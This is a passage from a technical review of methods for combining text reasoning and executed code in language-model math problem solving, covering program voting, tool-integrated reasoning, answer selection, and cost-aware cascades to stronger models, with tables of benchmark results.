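change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / cases

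This can also be written as:

change in accuracy = override rate × (share of overrides that rescue − share that regress)

A method can thus have little effect on accuracy either because it rarely overrides the vote or because it corrects about as many wrong answers as it replaces right ones with wrong ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show which happened.

### Overruling a vote with new programs

In the same experiment, each of the three models wrote eight programs for each of the 150 problems, without seeing the text solutions. The programs overruled the text vote if at least *k* of the eight agreed on a different answer. Programs that produced no usable answer did not count toward *k*, so *k* = 8 required all eight to work.

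Ma and Zhang prompted the models to compute the answer by exhaustive search, exact arithmetic, solving equations, or numerical methods with a check. If a full search would take too long, the program could use a formula but had to test it on small cases. Ma and Zhang rejected programs that only printed a fixed number, like the timetable program that contained only "12:15 P.M." Each program had 60 seconds to run.

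| Programs that had to agree | Overrides per 100 cases | Rescues | Regressions | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 5.0 | 2.81 | 0.67 | +2.15 points (0.37 to 4.15) |
| 6 of 8 | 3.9 | 2.59 | 0 | +2.59 points (1.04 to 4.37) |
| 7 of 8 | 3.3 | 2.52 | 0 | +2.52 points (0.96 to 4.30) |
| 8 of 8 | 1.8 | 1.70 | 0 | +1.70 points (0.52 to 3.19) |

Going from five programs to six eliminated the regressions and lost few rescues. About a third of the overrides at *k* = 6 replaced one wrong answer with another, which did not affect the score.

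Under the same rule, eight more text solutions gained only 0.74 points at *k* = 5 and 0.15 at *k* = 6, and never overruled the vote at *k* = 7 or 8. Ma and Zhang also let different models overrule each other's votes, but that mixes the effect of the method with that of using a stronger model.

### Why most wrong votes survived

At *k* = 6, the programs rescued only about 12% of the wrong votes (2.59 of 21.6 per 100 cases). The study breaks down what happened whenever the original vote was wrong:

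| Outcome at *k* = 6, wrong votes only | Eight programs | Eight more text solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than six usable answers | 40.1% | 8.9% |
| No answer reached six votes | 35.6% | 65.8% |
| Agreed with the wrong vote | 6.5% | 24.7% |
| Overruled the vote | 17.8% | 0.7% |

The most common obstacle was a lack of usable answers from the programs. This accounted for 66.8% of the wrong votes at *k* = 8, because a single crash or timeout was enough to block an override. Making the programs more reliable might therefore lead to more rescues than a better rule for counting their votes.

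The new text solutions nearly always produced enough answers, but they seldom agreed on a different one. They also repeated the wrong answer more often than the programs did. Fewer of the programs were usable, but that can't explain all of the difference, because even where at least six answers were usable, text agreed with the wrong vote about 27% of the time and code about 11%.

### Does the program have to run?

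Ma and Zhang also tested whether running the programs matters, using gpt-oss-20b and an earlier version of their rule. They compared running each program with asking the model to predict its output. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.8 to 6.5), while the predicted outputs never overruled a vote.

This agrees with Tong and colleagues' finding that models often get the wrong answer when they simulate a working program. But the experiment covered one model, and all 15 overrides came from five distinct problems. Ma and Zhang also don't claim to have isolated execution as the cause of the gains in their main comparison.

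### How safe is "no regressions"?

The absence of regressions at *k* = 6 and above rests on few problems. Three models and 150 problems make 450 model-problem pairs, and the rate of 0.67 regressions per 100 cases at *k* = 5 is equivalent to only three pairs. Each pair had three separate text votes, but the same eight programs were used for all three, so the repeats add no new evidence about the programs.

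At *k* = 8, the programs overruled votes on just eight distinct problems. Even if each override had independently carried a 30% risk of a regression, the chance of seeing none in eight would be 0.7^8, or about 6%. A stricter rule can also reduce regressions just by overruling fewer votes, without making the remaining overrides more trustworthy.

Ma and Zhang explored the lower thresholds after seeing test results, and they don't recommend any of them. Anyone who now chose *k* = 6 for its clean record would be choosing it partly because it was lucky. The overall gain is more reliable, since it stayed between 1.6 and 2.6 points at all four thresholds when they added the 33 other eligible problems, for a total of 183.

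### Translated and new programs side by side

Lu, Geng and Luo (2026), in *ACED*, compared both uses of code on the 1,319 GSM8K problems. In each case, a model wrote 16 text solutions per problem, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 16 programs. Their own rule, ACED, keeps the text vote's answer unless the combined evidence for another answer is stronger:

score = ln((*t* + 1)/(*t*₀ + 1)) + 4 × ln((*c* + 1)/(*c*₀ + 1))

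Here *t* and *c* are the numbers of text solutions and programs that give the new answer, and *t*₀ and *c*₀ are the same counts for the text vote's answer. The new answer replaces the text vote's answer if the score is above zero. Lu and colleagues chose the weight of 4 using 500 training problems.

Suppose nine text solutions to the bus problem give 3 minutes and six give 9. If seven programs give each answer, the score for 9 minutes is ln(7/10) = −0.36, and 3 remains the answer. If eight programs give 9 and six give 3, the score is −0.36 + 4 × ln(9/7) = +0.65, and 9 replaces 3.

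| Method | Problems right | Rescues | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text vote, Qwen2.5-0.5B** | 419 | | |
| Filter with translated programs (PROVE) | 654 | 244 | 9 |
| ACED, text answers only | 769 | 353 | 3 |
| Vote among new programs | 1,090 | 692 | 21 |
| ACED, any answer | 1,146 | 733 | 6 |
| **Text vote, Qwen2.5-7B** | 1,053 | | |
| ACED, text answers only | 1,152 | 117 | 18 |
| Vote among new programs | 1,090 | 129 | 92 |
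| ACED, any answer | 1,169 | 152 | 36 |

The large gains over the 0.5B model mostly show that a 7B coding model is better at mathematics. The lower half of the table is a fairer comparison because the text and code models are the same size. In that half, replacing every text answer with the programs' answer corrected 129 wrong answers (rescues) but made 92 correct answers wrong (regressions). ACED had more rescues and fewer than half as many regressions. However, the text solutions were limited to 256 tokens, which may have cut some of them short and lowered the text model's accuracy.

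New programs also did better than translated ones at choosing among the 0.5B model's existing answers, with 353 rescues compared with 244. Liang and colleagues, however, found that translation worked better than having their coding model solve each problem itself and discarding every text solution that disagreed. They attribute this to translation being easier than solving. Both results can hold if the better method depends on the coding model's strength. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was far more capable than the 0.5B model whose answers it checked, and ACED also let its programs vote instead of treating one answer as decisive.

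The wording of the prompt mattered more than the scoring rule for combining votes. The plain program vote used a standard prompt, while ACED prompted the model to identify which quantity the question asks for before writing code. With the 0.5B text model, ACED got 56 more problems right than the plain program vote. The programs written with ACED's prompt accounted for 53 of these, and the scoring rule added the other three. This fits the pattern of code failing mainly at the setup stage, where reading the question more carefully can help.

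### New programs can repeat old mistakes

Lu and colleagues examined all six of ACED's regressions with the 0.5B text model. In each one, several programs had misinterpreted the problem in the same way. In a problem about the distance remaining after four days of driving, all 16 programs subtracted only one day's distance and returned 1,630 instead of 655. In another, all 16 left out a detour. Requiring all the programs to agree would not have prevented either regression.

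The programs in that experiment came from a separate coding model. When the same model writes both the text answer and the program, the program may repeat an answer that the model first worked out in words. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* examines cases where that first answer was wrong, using scheduling, logic and planning puzzles. None of the 19 programs that simply printed the answer was correct. Another 84 programs ran their own search, and 32% found a correct solution, but 37 printed the same wrong answer that the model had reached in words.

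The study also tried to stop models from solving the problem before writing the program by replacing the values in each problem with placeholders. The program received the real values only when it ran. In the bus problem, the model would have to write a program that works for any starting time, interval and arrival time. This method removed 97% of the advance solving without reducing accuracy. It would be harder to apply to contest problems whose solution depends on a special property of the given numbers.

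## Does combining still help when one model writes text and code in the same solution?

The methods described so far combine finished answers. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model reads its program's output while working on the solution, so it can drop a bad formula before it gives an answer. This may already provide some of the gain from voting, judging or checking, leaving fewer mistakes for a second method to correct.

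### One solution, with a correction

A tool-integrated solution to the bus problem could go like this. The code counts time in minutes past midnight, so 395 is 6:35 and 470 is 7:50.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | Divide the time since the first bus by 12 and take the remainder. |
| Code | `print((470 - 395) % 12)` |
| Output | `3` |
| Text | As a check, find the first departure at or after 7:50. |
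| Code | `print(min(t for t in range(395, 600, 12) if t >= 470))` |
| Output | `479` |
| Text | That is 7:59, 9 minutes after 7:50. The 3 minutes were the time since the last bus. The wait is 9 minutes. |

Plain code reasoning would have stopped at the first output and returned 3. The correction worked because the second program used a different approach, whereas rerunning the first formula would have printed 3 again.

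Lin and Xu give a real example from their Qwen3-8B model. A polygon has *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of a different length *b*, and its corners lie on a circle of radius *a* + *b*. For how many pairs (*m*, *n*) up to 100 is this possible? The model worked out in words that, with *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the sides must satisfy

*m* × arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* × arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

It then wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs and printed 940, the correct answer. The solution needed both text and code, because the program relied on the equation and checking 10,000 pairs in words would be impractical.

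### How much does access to code add?

The cleanest comparison runs the same trained model with and without Python. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* with TRICE-30B, a Qwen3 model they had trained to alternate between text and code. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven commercial models on PyMath, a set of 1,000 competition problems for which a judge model had rated Python helpful but not sufficient. *AgentMath* (2025) lists scores for two OpenAI models on AIME 2025.

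| Model | Problems | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| TRICE-30B | AIME 2025 | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| TRICE-30B | Harvard-MIT tournament 2025 | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| TRICE-30B | BeyondAIME | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | PyMath | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| o4-mini | PyMath | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | PyMath | 28.0% | 40.5% |
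| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PyMath | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PyMath | 30.0% | 28.7% |

The gain depends heavily on the model. On the same 1,000 problems, o4-mini gained 19 points and GPT-4.1-mini lost one.

How much code helps also depends on the type of problem. On the 329 generated combinatorial problems in *MathConstraint* (2026), using Python raised Claude 4.6 Sonnet's accuracy from 18.5% to 70.5%. Most of Sonnet's Python calls were brute-force loops, which suit such problems.

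Code also seems to help on problems with no obvious algorithm. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each of their 512 olympiad-level problems by how directly a standard algorithm would solve it. The tool model's lead over the text model was largest on the most algorithmic problems. On the least algorithmic ones, it still solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 256 attempts, although its extra training may account for some of that gap.

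The available figures for the frontier models of 2026 are harder to interpret. R&D World (2026) lists scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects. Tools raised Claude Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 49.8% to 57.9%, and GPT-5.5 from 41.4% to 52.2%. These gains can't be credited to code alone, because notes on how Anthropic tested the earlier Mythos Preview (*Humanity's Last Exam*) include web search among the tools.

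Given these results, a separate text answer can add little on the easier contests. TRICE-30B with Python got only 2 of 240 attempts at AIME 2025 wrong, so even always choosing the correct answer when either method found it would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. A text answer could help more on BeyondAIME, where the model failed 17.5% of the time. But in Lin and Xu's comparison, adding text attempts to tool attempts helped no more than adding further tool attempts.

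### When access to code makes things worse

Offering a model Python can lower its accuracy even if it hardly uses it. Cheng and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models the BeyondAIME problems with and without a Python tool, before any training in how to use it:

| Model | Text only | With Python | Python calls per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
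| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

The 30B thinking model almost never called Python, so bad programs can't explain its 8-point drop. The altered prompt is a more likely cause. A fair comparison of text reasoning with tool use therefore needs a text-only run without Python access, because a model that has Python but doesn't use it may do worse than usual.

When models do call Python, they may do so too late. In one of the study's examples, Qwen3-30B-Thinking used Burnside's lemma, a formula for counting arrangements up to symmetry, and got 2420/32 = 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. The model then made a single Python call with the same faulty numbers. The program used whole-number division, which dropped the fraction and hid the error, and the model answered 75. TRICE-30B used code at each stage of the same method and got the correct answer,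 88.

*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes a different problem, which it calls "Tool Ignored": models lack good criteria for when to trust the code's output over their own reasoning.

Training a model only on tool-integrated solutions can also damage its text reasoning. After Cheng and colleagues trained the 4B model this way, its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Without an interpreter, it still wrote programs, made up their outputs, and reached the output limit on 44% of its attempts. With text solutions included in the training data, accuracy was 49.0%. Anyone who plans to combine text and tool-integrated answers from the same model should check that it can still solve problems in text.

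Correct answers can also rest on weaker reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the term "tool-induced myopia" for solutions that replace an argument with whatever the code can compute. The polygon solution is arguably a mild case, because the model got the right count without finding the rule behind it. The construction works exactly when one of the two numbers is below 6 and the other is above 6, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs.

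To measure the effect, the team had GPT-5 compare solutions that the same model wrote with and without Python, using only problems with correct final answers. On average, GPT-5 preferred the solution without Python 52.4% of the time, a small difference that reversed for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The kinds of errors changed more consistently. With Python, models made fewer arithmetic errors but more logic errors and unsupported assumptions, which a second program is less likely to fix.

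### Choosing among tool-integrated solutions

Even if one tool-integrated solution already combines text and code, a system can still draw many of them and choose. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, trained models of four sizes that can solve a problem in text, solve it with Python, or pick the best of several solutions. They call the third ability GenSelect. It works as follows:

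1. The model writes 64 solutions, each with a summary of at most 2,048 tokens.
2. It reads 16 of the summaries at a time, compares them, and picks one.
3. It repeats this 64 times with different sets of 16, and the answer it picks most often wins.

To create training examples, the team gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, groups of 2 to 16 summaries, each with at least one right and one wrong answer. They kept the roughly 566,000 cases in which the model chose a right answer.

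These are the results on 196 problems from the Harvard-MIT tournaments of 2024 and 2025. GenSelect chose among the tool-integrated solutions.

| Model | One text solution | One tool solution | Text vote (64) | Tool vote (64) | GenSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 39.9% | 37.2% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| 7B | 49.7% | 54.6% | 57.7% | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| 14B | 52.1% | 58.6% | 60.7% | 70.9% | 72.4% |
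| 32B | 53.0% | 59.7% | 59.2% | 70.9% | 73.5% |

Voting helped the tool-integrated solutions more than the text solutions, so it was still useful when each solution already used code. Using GenSelect to select among the solutions then added 1.5 to 2.6 points, or three to five problems. On 975 harder math questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GenSelect raised the 32B model's accuracy from 12.5% to 15.7%, or about 31 questions, which is stronger evidence that selection can improve on voting.

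*GenSelect* (2025) found that another trained selector, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which was trained to score solutions, did worse than a plain vote on a set of 256 contest problems that includes these 196.

Single-solution accuracy can be misleading. The 1.5B model's tool-integrated solutions were less accurate than its text solutions when scored one at a time, but more accurate when the answer was chosen by vote. About 40% of the tool-integrated solutions never reached an answer, compared with 2% of the text solutions. An unfinished solution counts as wrong when scored alone but is left out of a vote.

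### How the AIMO-2 winners combined text and code

The team won the second AIMO competition with 34 of 50 problems, but GenSelect played no part in the winning entry because the time limit was too strict. Instead, they combined text and code inside the model itself. They first trained a 14B model on text solutions, then trained it further on 15,000 tool-integrated ones. Finally, they averaged the two versions, number by number:

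merged model = 0.3 × text version + 0.7 × tool version

Since the tool version started from the text version, this amounts to keeping 70% of the change that the second round of training made.

| Version | Vote of 16 | Right answer among the 16 | Tokens per solution | Code runs per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.9% | 76.2% | 11,203 | none |
| Tool | 66.8% | 80.1% | 15,834 | 2.73 |
| Merged | 69.1% | 81.3% | 12,489 | 0.85 |

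The merged model solved only about six more of the 256 problems than the tool version. But it wrote shorter solutions and ran code less than a third as often, which mattered in a competition with a time limit.

### Do different kinds of solver beat one good one?

*TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether mixing text and code still helps. It uses 15 agents, which are versions of the same model with different instructions and tools. Some reason only in text, some can run Python, some can search the web, and some can do both. In each round, every agent reads all the answers from the previous round and writes a new one. After at least two rounds, the model decides whether to stop. Once it stops, the agents' answers go to a vote.

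The team compared the 15 agents with simpler systems that used about the same number of model calls. AIME here means the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| System | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among copies of one tool-using agent | 94.3% | 80.0% | 28.4% |
| One kind of agent, sharing answers | 95.0% | 80.6% | 29.0% |
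| Three kinds of agent, sharing answers | 95.3% | 81.2% | 30.2% |
| Fifteen kinds of agent, sharing answers | 96.7% | 83.3% | 32.3% |

Comparing the second row with the last isolates the effect of variety. On AIME, variety adds 1.7 points for Pro and 2.7 for Flash, or about one or two problems. On the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it adds 3.3 points, or about 80 questions, which is much less likely to be luck. However, that test covers many subjects besides math, and the agents also differ in whether and how they search the web. The results therefore support mixing different solvers but don't show how much of the gain comes from mixing text with code.

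As the agents shared answers, they converged on one and often dropped a correct answer that only a minority had given. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions that at least one of the 15 agents answered correctly fell from 51.9% in the first round to 33.9% in the sixth, while the average agent's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 32.4%.

### Giving each vote a different prompt

A simpler way to add variety is to change only the prompt. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tried this in the third AIMO competition, which had 50 olympiad-level problems and a limit of five hours on one graphics processor. For each problem, gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at temperature 1.0, stopping early if four agreed. A weighted vote then chose the answer.

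In all eight attempts, the model could run Python and read the results, so the experiment compared prompting strategies, not separate text and code methods. The standard prompt told the model to plan, work step by step and check its work. The other prompts told it to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply a known technique.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
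|---|---|
| Standard only | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| 5 standard, 1 of each other | 40 |
| 3 standard, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Work backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |
| Write equations before code | 39 |
| Code first | 41, 38 and 34 |

The three mixes averaged 39.3, the same as the standard prompt. Each was also within ordinary run-to-run variation, since the 21 standard runs ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The scores therefore don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety made performance worse.

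A single run can be misleading. The code-first prompt scored 41 on its first run, which looked like an improvement, but it averaged 37.7 over three runs.

The experiment rules out a large gain from mixing these prompts, but it could not have detected a small one. Saparkhan and colleagues gained about one percentage point by mixing text and code, which would be half a problem out of 50. With a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, detecting that gain with reasonable confidence would take roughly 90 runs of each setup.

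### Why the correlation estimate proves nothing

Nitarach's explanation is that a high temperature already makes the attempts' errors uncorrelated, so different prompts have nothing left to improve. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation between attempts, calculated separately for each problem. If *v* of *N* attempts are right and *p* = *v*/*N*, the estimate is:

ρ = [*v*(*v* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

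All 19 problems for which Nitarach could calculate this gave a negative number. But the formula gives a negative number for any set of votes that includes both right and wrong answers. The top line simplifies to:

*p* × [(*v* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *v*/*N*] = −*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1)

Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) leaves ρ = −1/(*N* − 1), which depends only on the number of attempts, not on how many were right. This gives −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen, the same values that Nitarach lists.

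If six of eight attempts are right, the average is 75%. Setting aside one right attempt leaves five right out of seven, or 71%. Right answers therefore seem to make other right answers slightly less likely, but only because the average includes the attempt that was set aside.

The estimate also can't support Nitarach's claim that wrong answers scatter across many values, because the formula doesn't use the wrong answers. A meaningful estimate has to compare success rates across problems, as Yu and colleagues did when they found correlations of about 0.5 on GSM8K and MATH. They tested smaller models on easier problems, so the correlation for gpt-oss-120b remains unknown. The competition scores don't depend on this estimate.

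### How much a better selector could gain

The competition's hosts estimated that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b include at least one right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems (95% confidence interval 43 to 48). Nitarach puts the gap between this and the best voting score, 42, at six points, but 45.5 minus 42 is 3.5. The average score, 39.3, is a fairer comparison because the 42 came from the luckiest of many runs, and the gap to it is 6.2 points.

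Nitarach attributes the whole gap to voting, arguing that the right answer was among the eight attempts but lost the vote. But some of the gap must come from the number of attempts, because 20 attempts will include a right answer more often than eight. Perfect selection from only eight attempts would therefore gain somewhat less than 6.2 problems. Nitarach suggests using code to check candidate answers against the problem's conditions, but did not test this.

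## What does combining cost, and when is a stronger model the better choice?

A selector can only choose among answers that someone has paid to generate. Combining text and code costs more than a single text solution in several ways:

- It takes more solutions, from two for one pair to 40 for a full vote.
- Text and code need separate prompts, often with worked examples in each, and a judge needs a third.
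- Programs need processor time and a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no harm.
- Each step that has to wait for an earlier one adds delay.
- Someone has to maintain two answer formats, for example by checking that the software still matches 1/2 with 0.5 after a change of model.

Companies that offer models usually charge by the token, with one rate for input and a higher one for output.

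### How many tokens does each approach use?

Saparkhan and colleagues counted input and output tokens together. These are averages per problem over their five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1:

| | Text vote (40) | Text and code vote (20 + 20) | Text vote that stops at a clear majority | Stop at the first text-code match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36,500 | 33,000 | 4,800 | 2,100 |
| MATH | 60,000 | 54,700 | 18,300 | 11,000 |
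| FinQA | 252,900 | 247,400 | 44,200 | 23,600 |
| All five datasets | 81,700 | 78,400 | 15,100 | 8,300 |

Replacing half of the text solutions with programs made the full vote use slightly fewer tokens, because the code prompts were shorter. Nearly all of the savings came from stopping early. Stopping at the first match used about a tenth as many tokens as the full text vote, but a little over half as many as a text vote that also stops early.

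FinQA raises the average token counts. One text solution used about 6,300 tokens on FinQA, compared with 900 on GSM8K, presumably because each FinQA prompt contains part of a company report. Without FinQA, the averages are about 39,000 tokens for the full text vote and 4,500 for the first match.

Running a program took 0.42 seconds on average, and the first-match rule required running about two programs per problem. Contest problems can need far more computation. Ma and Zhang allowed each program 60 seconds and 6 GB of memory.

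Stopping early uses fewer tokens but may not produce a faster answer. A full vote can draw all 40 solutions at once, so it takes about as long as the slowest one. A rule that stops early has to compare each pair before drawing another. On MATH, the first-match rule needed 8.1 samples, or about four rounds.

The version of the rule that calculates a probability also requires computation before it can be used. To estimate its three numbers, Saparkhan and colleagues drew 40 samples for each of 500 training problems, or 20,000 solutions per model. At the average rate, this uses about as many tokens as applying the first-match rule to 4,700 problems. The first-match rule is simpler and was almost as accurate.

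### Does a judge really cut the bill from $180 to $29?

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues reported that ChatGPT solved 88.2% of the 1,319 GSM8K problems for $29.29 when it generated five pairs of solutions per problem and a judge chose whenever a pair disagreed. A vote among 80 text solutions reached the same accuracy but cost $179.68.

That comparison makes the judge look better than it is, because 40 text solutions reached 88.3% for half the price. Most of the money also went to processing the same prompts repeatedly. The published totals fit prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, and input made up about 92% of the tokens for the five judged pairs.

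Some services let a user draw many solutions from one prompt and pay for the prompt once. Yue and colleagues calculate their costs this way. Applying the same rule to the text and code prompts here, but still charging for every call to the judge, gives the last column:

| ChatGPT on GSM8K | Accuracy | Reported cost | Cost if each prompt counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 text solutions | 87.4% | $33.69 | about $7 |
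| 40 text solutions | 88.3% | $89.84 | about $16 |
| 80 text solutions | 88.2% | $179.68 | about $31 |
| 5 judged pairs | 88.2% | $29.29 | about $12 |
| 15 judged pairs | 89.2% | $87.87 | about $26 |

The judged pairs are still cheaper than 40 text solutions, but by a quarter rather than a factor of six. Calls to the judge make up about 14% of the $29.29 cost.

### Paying for a stronger model only when answers disagree

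A disagreement between text and code can also serve as a signal to ask a better model. A system that starts with a cheap model and passes difficult questions to an expensive one is called a cascade. Yue and colleagues were the first to base one on agreement between text and code. GPT-4's output tokens cost 30 times as much as GPT-3.5-turbo's at the time. Their cascade works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo writes up to 20 solutions, half in text and half in code.
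2. If the answers are consistent enough, the most common one stands.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4 writes three text solutions, and a vote among them decides.

The team tried two definitions of "consistent enough". In one, the most common answer needs a minimum vote share. In the other, the text vote and the code vote must have the same winner. Either way, the average cost per question is:

cost of the weaker model + (share of questions passed on × cost of the stronger model)

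The tests covered three sets of math problems (GSM8K, ASDiv and TabMWP) and three sets of questions about dates, directions, and cause and effect. The table compares versions of the cascade whose thresholds put the average cost near 40% of the cost of having GPT-4 write three solutions for every question.

| | Accuracy, all six sets | Cost | Accuracy, math sets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone, text vote | 82.1% | 12% | 85.8% | 11% |
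| Cascade, one text prompt | 90.4% | 39% | 93.7% | 42% |
| Cascade, two text prompts | 91.8% | 43% | 94.4% | 44% |
| Cascade, text and code | 92.9% | 43% | 94.6% | 39% |
| GPT-4 alone, one text solution | 92.6% | 74% | 94.3% | 78% |
| GPT-4 alone, vote of three | 93.1% | 100% | 95.1% | 100% |

The cascade using both text and code came within 0.2 points of GPT-4's vote at about 43% of the cost. GPT-3.5's own samples account for about 12 of those 43 percentage points, so GPT-4 must have answered roughly three questions in ten. The version that only compares the winning text and code answers needs no threshold and scored 92.5% at 40% of the cost.

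The saving is smaller for someone who would have asked GPT-4 only once. One GPT-4 solution scored 92.6% and cost 74% as much as three, again because the prompt is charged only once when three are sampled. The cascade cost 42% less than one GPT-4 solution.

On the math sets, code also added less than the overall average suggests. The cascade with two text prompts was 0.2 points less accurate than the one with text and code, though it cost five percentage points more. Much of code's overall advantage came from Navigate, a set of questions about directions.

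### Why a wrong program can still be useful

In one of the team's examples, Juan and Carlos sell lemonade for $10 a gallon, and each gallon takes $3 of lemons and $2 of sugar. The task is to find how much they spent on lemons if they made $25 in profit. The profit is $5 per gallon, so they sold five gallons and spent $15 on lemons. GPT-3.5's text solution treated the $10 as profit, got 2.5 gallons, and answered $7.50. A second text prompt with different worked examples led to the same mistake, but the program gave the correct answer.

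Yue and colleagues looked at questions that text reasoning got wrong and code reasoning answered differently. Code solved 43% of them and made a different mistake on the other 57%. Both outcomes help in a cascade, because any disagreement can send the question to GPT-4. Code can therefore be more useful for flagging wrong answers than for supplying right ones, which may be why mixing the two methods helped more than changing the examples in the prompt.

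Other ways of spotting difficult questions did worse. The team trained a small model to predict from the question and GPT-3.5's answer whether to call GPT-4, and also asked GPT-3.5 itself. The best of these reached 89.2% on GSM8K, compared with 95.1% for the cascade with text and code. Drawing 40 samples instead of 20 raised the cost without identifying difficult questions any better.

Showing GPT-4 the two conflicting answers as hints greatly lowered its accuracy on GSM8K. The first model also has to be reasonably good. Llama-2-13B contributed little because it seldom gave consistent answers to GSM8K problems.

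### When does a cascade stop paying?

A question that a cascade passes on costs more than asking the stronger model directly, because the user pays for both models. The cascade saves money overall only if the weaker model settles enough questions by itself. It also tends to lose some accuracy, so its value depends on what a mistake costs. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put everything into dollars:

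total cost per question = price of the answer + (price of delay × time taken) + (price of an error × error rate)

One study tested cascades on the hardest level of MATH, with the reasoning model Qwen3-235B as the stronger model. A weaker model answered first, estimated the probability that its answer was right, and passed the question on if that probability was too low. When waiting cost nothing, asking Qwen3-235B directly was generally better than using a cascade if an error cost more than $0.10. This threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $30 per hour and to $1,000 at $600 per hour, because the weaker models answered much faster.

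One cascade broke the pattern. With Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, the cascade beat Qwen3-235B alone at error prices up to $10,000, although Llama 3.1 405B on its own did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. It was better at recognizing its own mistakes. A formula shows why this matters:

cascade's error rate = (1 − *d*) × *e*₁ + *d* × *e*₂ + cov₂ − cov₁

Here *d* is the share of questions passed on, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates of the weaker and the stronger model, and each covariance measures how far passing a question on coincides with that model's errors. Suppose the weaker model gets 20% of questions wrong and passes on 30%, including three quarters of its mistakes. Then cov₁ is 0.15 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.09, which lowers the cascade's errors by nine per 100 questions compared with passing on the same number at random. The cov₂ term offsets some of this reduction, because the questions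 the stronger model receives are harder than average.

Zellinger and Thomson tested each cascade on only 250 questions. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have made its self-checks look better than they were. They didn't try text-code agreement as the signal, so it is unclear whether that would have changed the thresholds.

A 2026 cascade by Liu asks two models first and adds two more only if those two disagree. It matched the accuracy of always asking all four, scoring 95.6% on MATH-500 with an average of 2.2 calls per problem and 70.0% on AIME 2024 with 3.2 calls. A vote among 32 samples from one of the models, Qwen3-235B, reached only 43.3% on AIME 2024. But Liu notes that the panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. Someone who already knows which model is best may therefore not need the other three.

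### Is the combination better than the stronger model alone?

Ma and Zhang made this comparison on their 150 contest problems. They took the answer chosen by a vote among 16 text solutions from one model, and replaced it if at least five of eight text solutions from a second model agreed on a different answer. The table shows the results when the second model was more accurate than the first, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

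| First model | Second model | Gain over the first model | Difference from the second model's eight solutions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | +14.0 (8.9 to 19.6) | −0.4 (−3.1 to 2.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | +7.1 (3.6 to 11.3) | −1.3 (−5.8 to 3.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | +4.7 (1.1 to 8.7) | +2.0 (−0.4 to 4.7) |

The 14-point gain in the first row did not require the 16 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-8B. A plain vote among Qwen3-30B's eight solutions scored 84.0%, slightly more than the combination. Requiring more agreement lowered the combination's accuracy, because it kept more of the weaker model's wrong answers. When all eight solutions had to agree, the combination scored 13.6 points below Qwen3-30B.

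The third row is more favorable to combining. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B are closer in accuracy (81.3% and 84.2% with 16 solutions each), and combining them may have helped slightly, though the interval includes zero.

For someone using a weak model, switching to a stronger one helped far more here than adding code. Moving from DeepSeek-R1-8B to Qwen3-30B raised the accuracy of the 16-solution vote by 14.6 points, while letting program outputs override the vote added about 2.6 points on average across the three models. The two options can be combined, since Qwen3-30B can also write programs.

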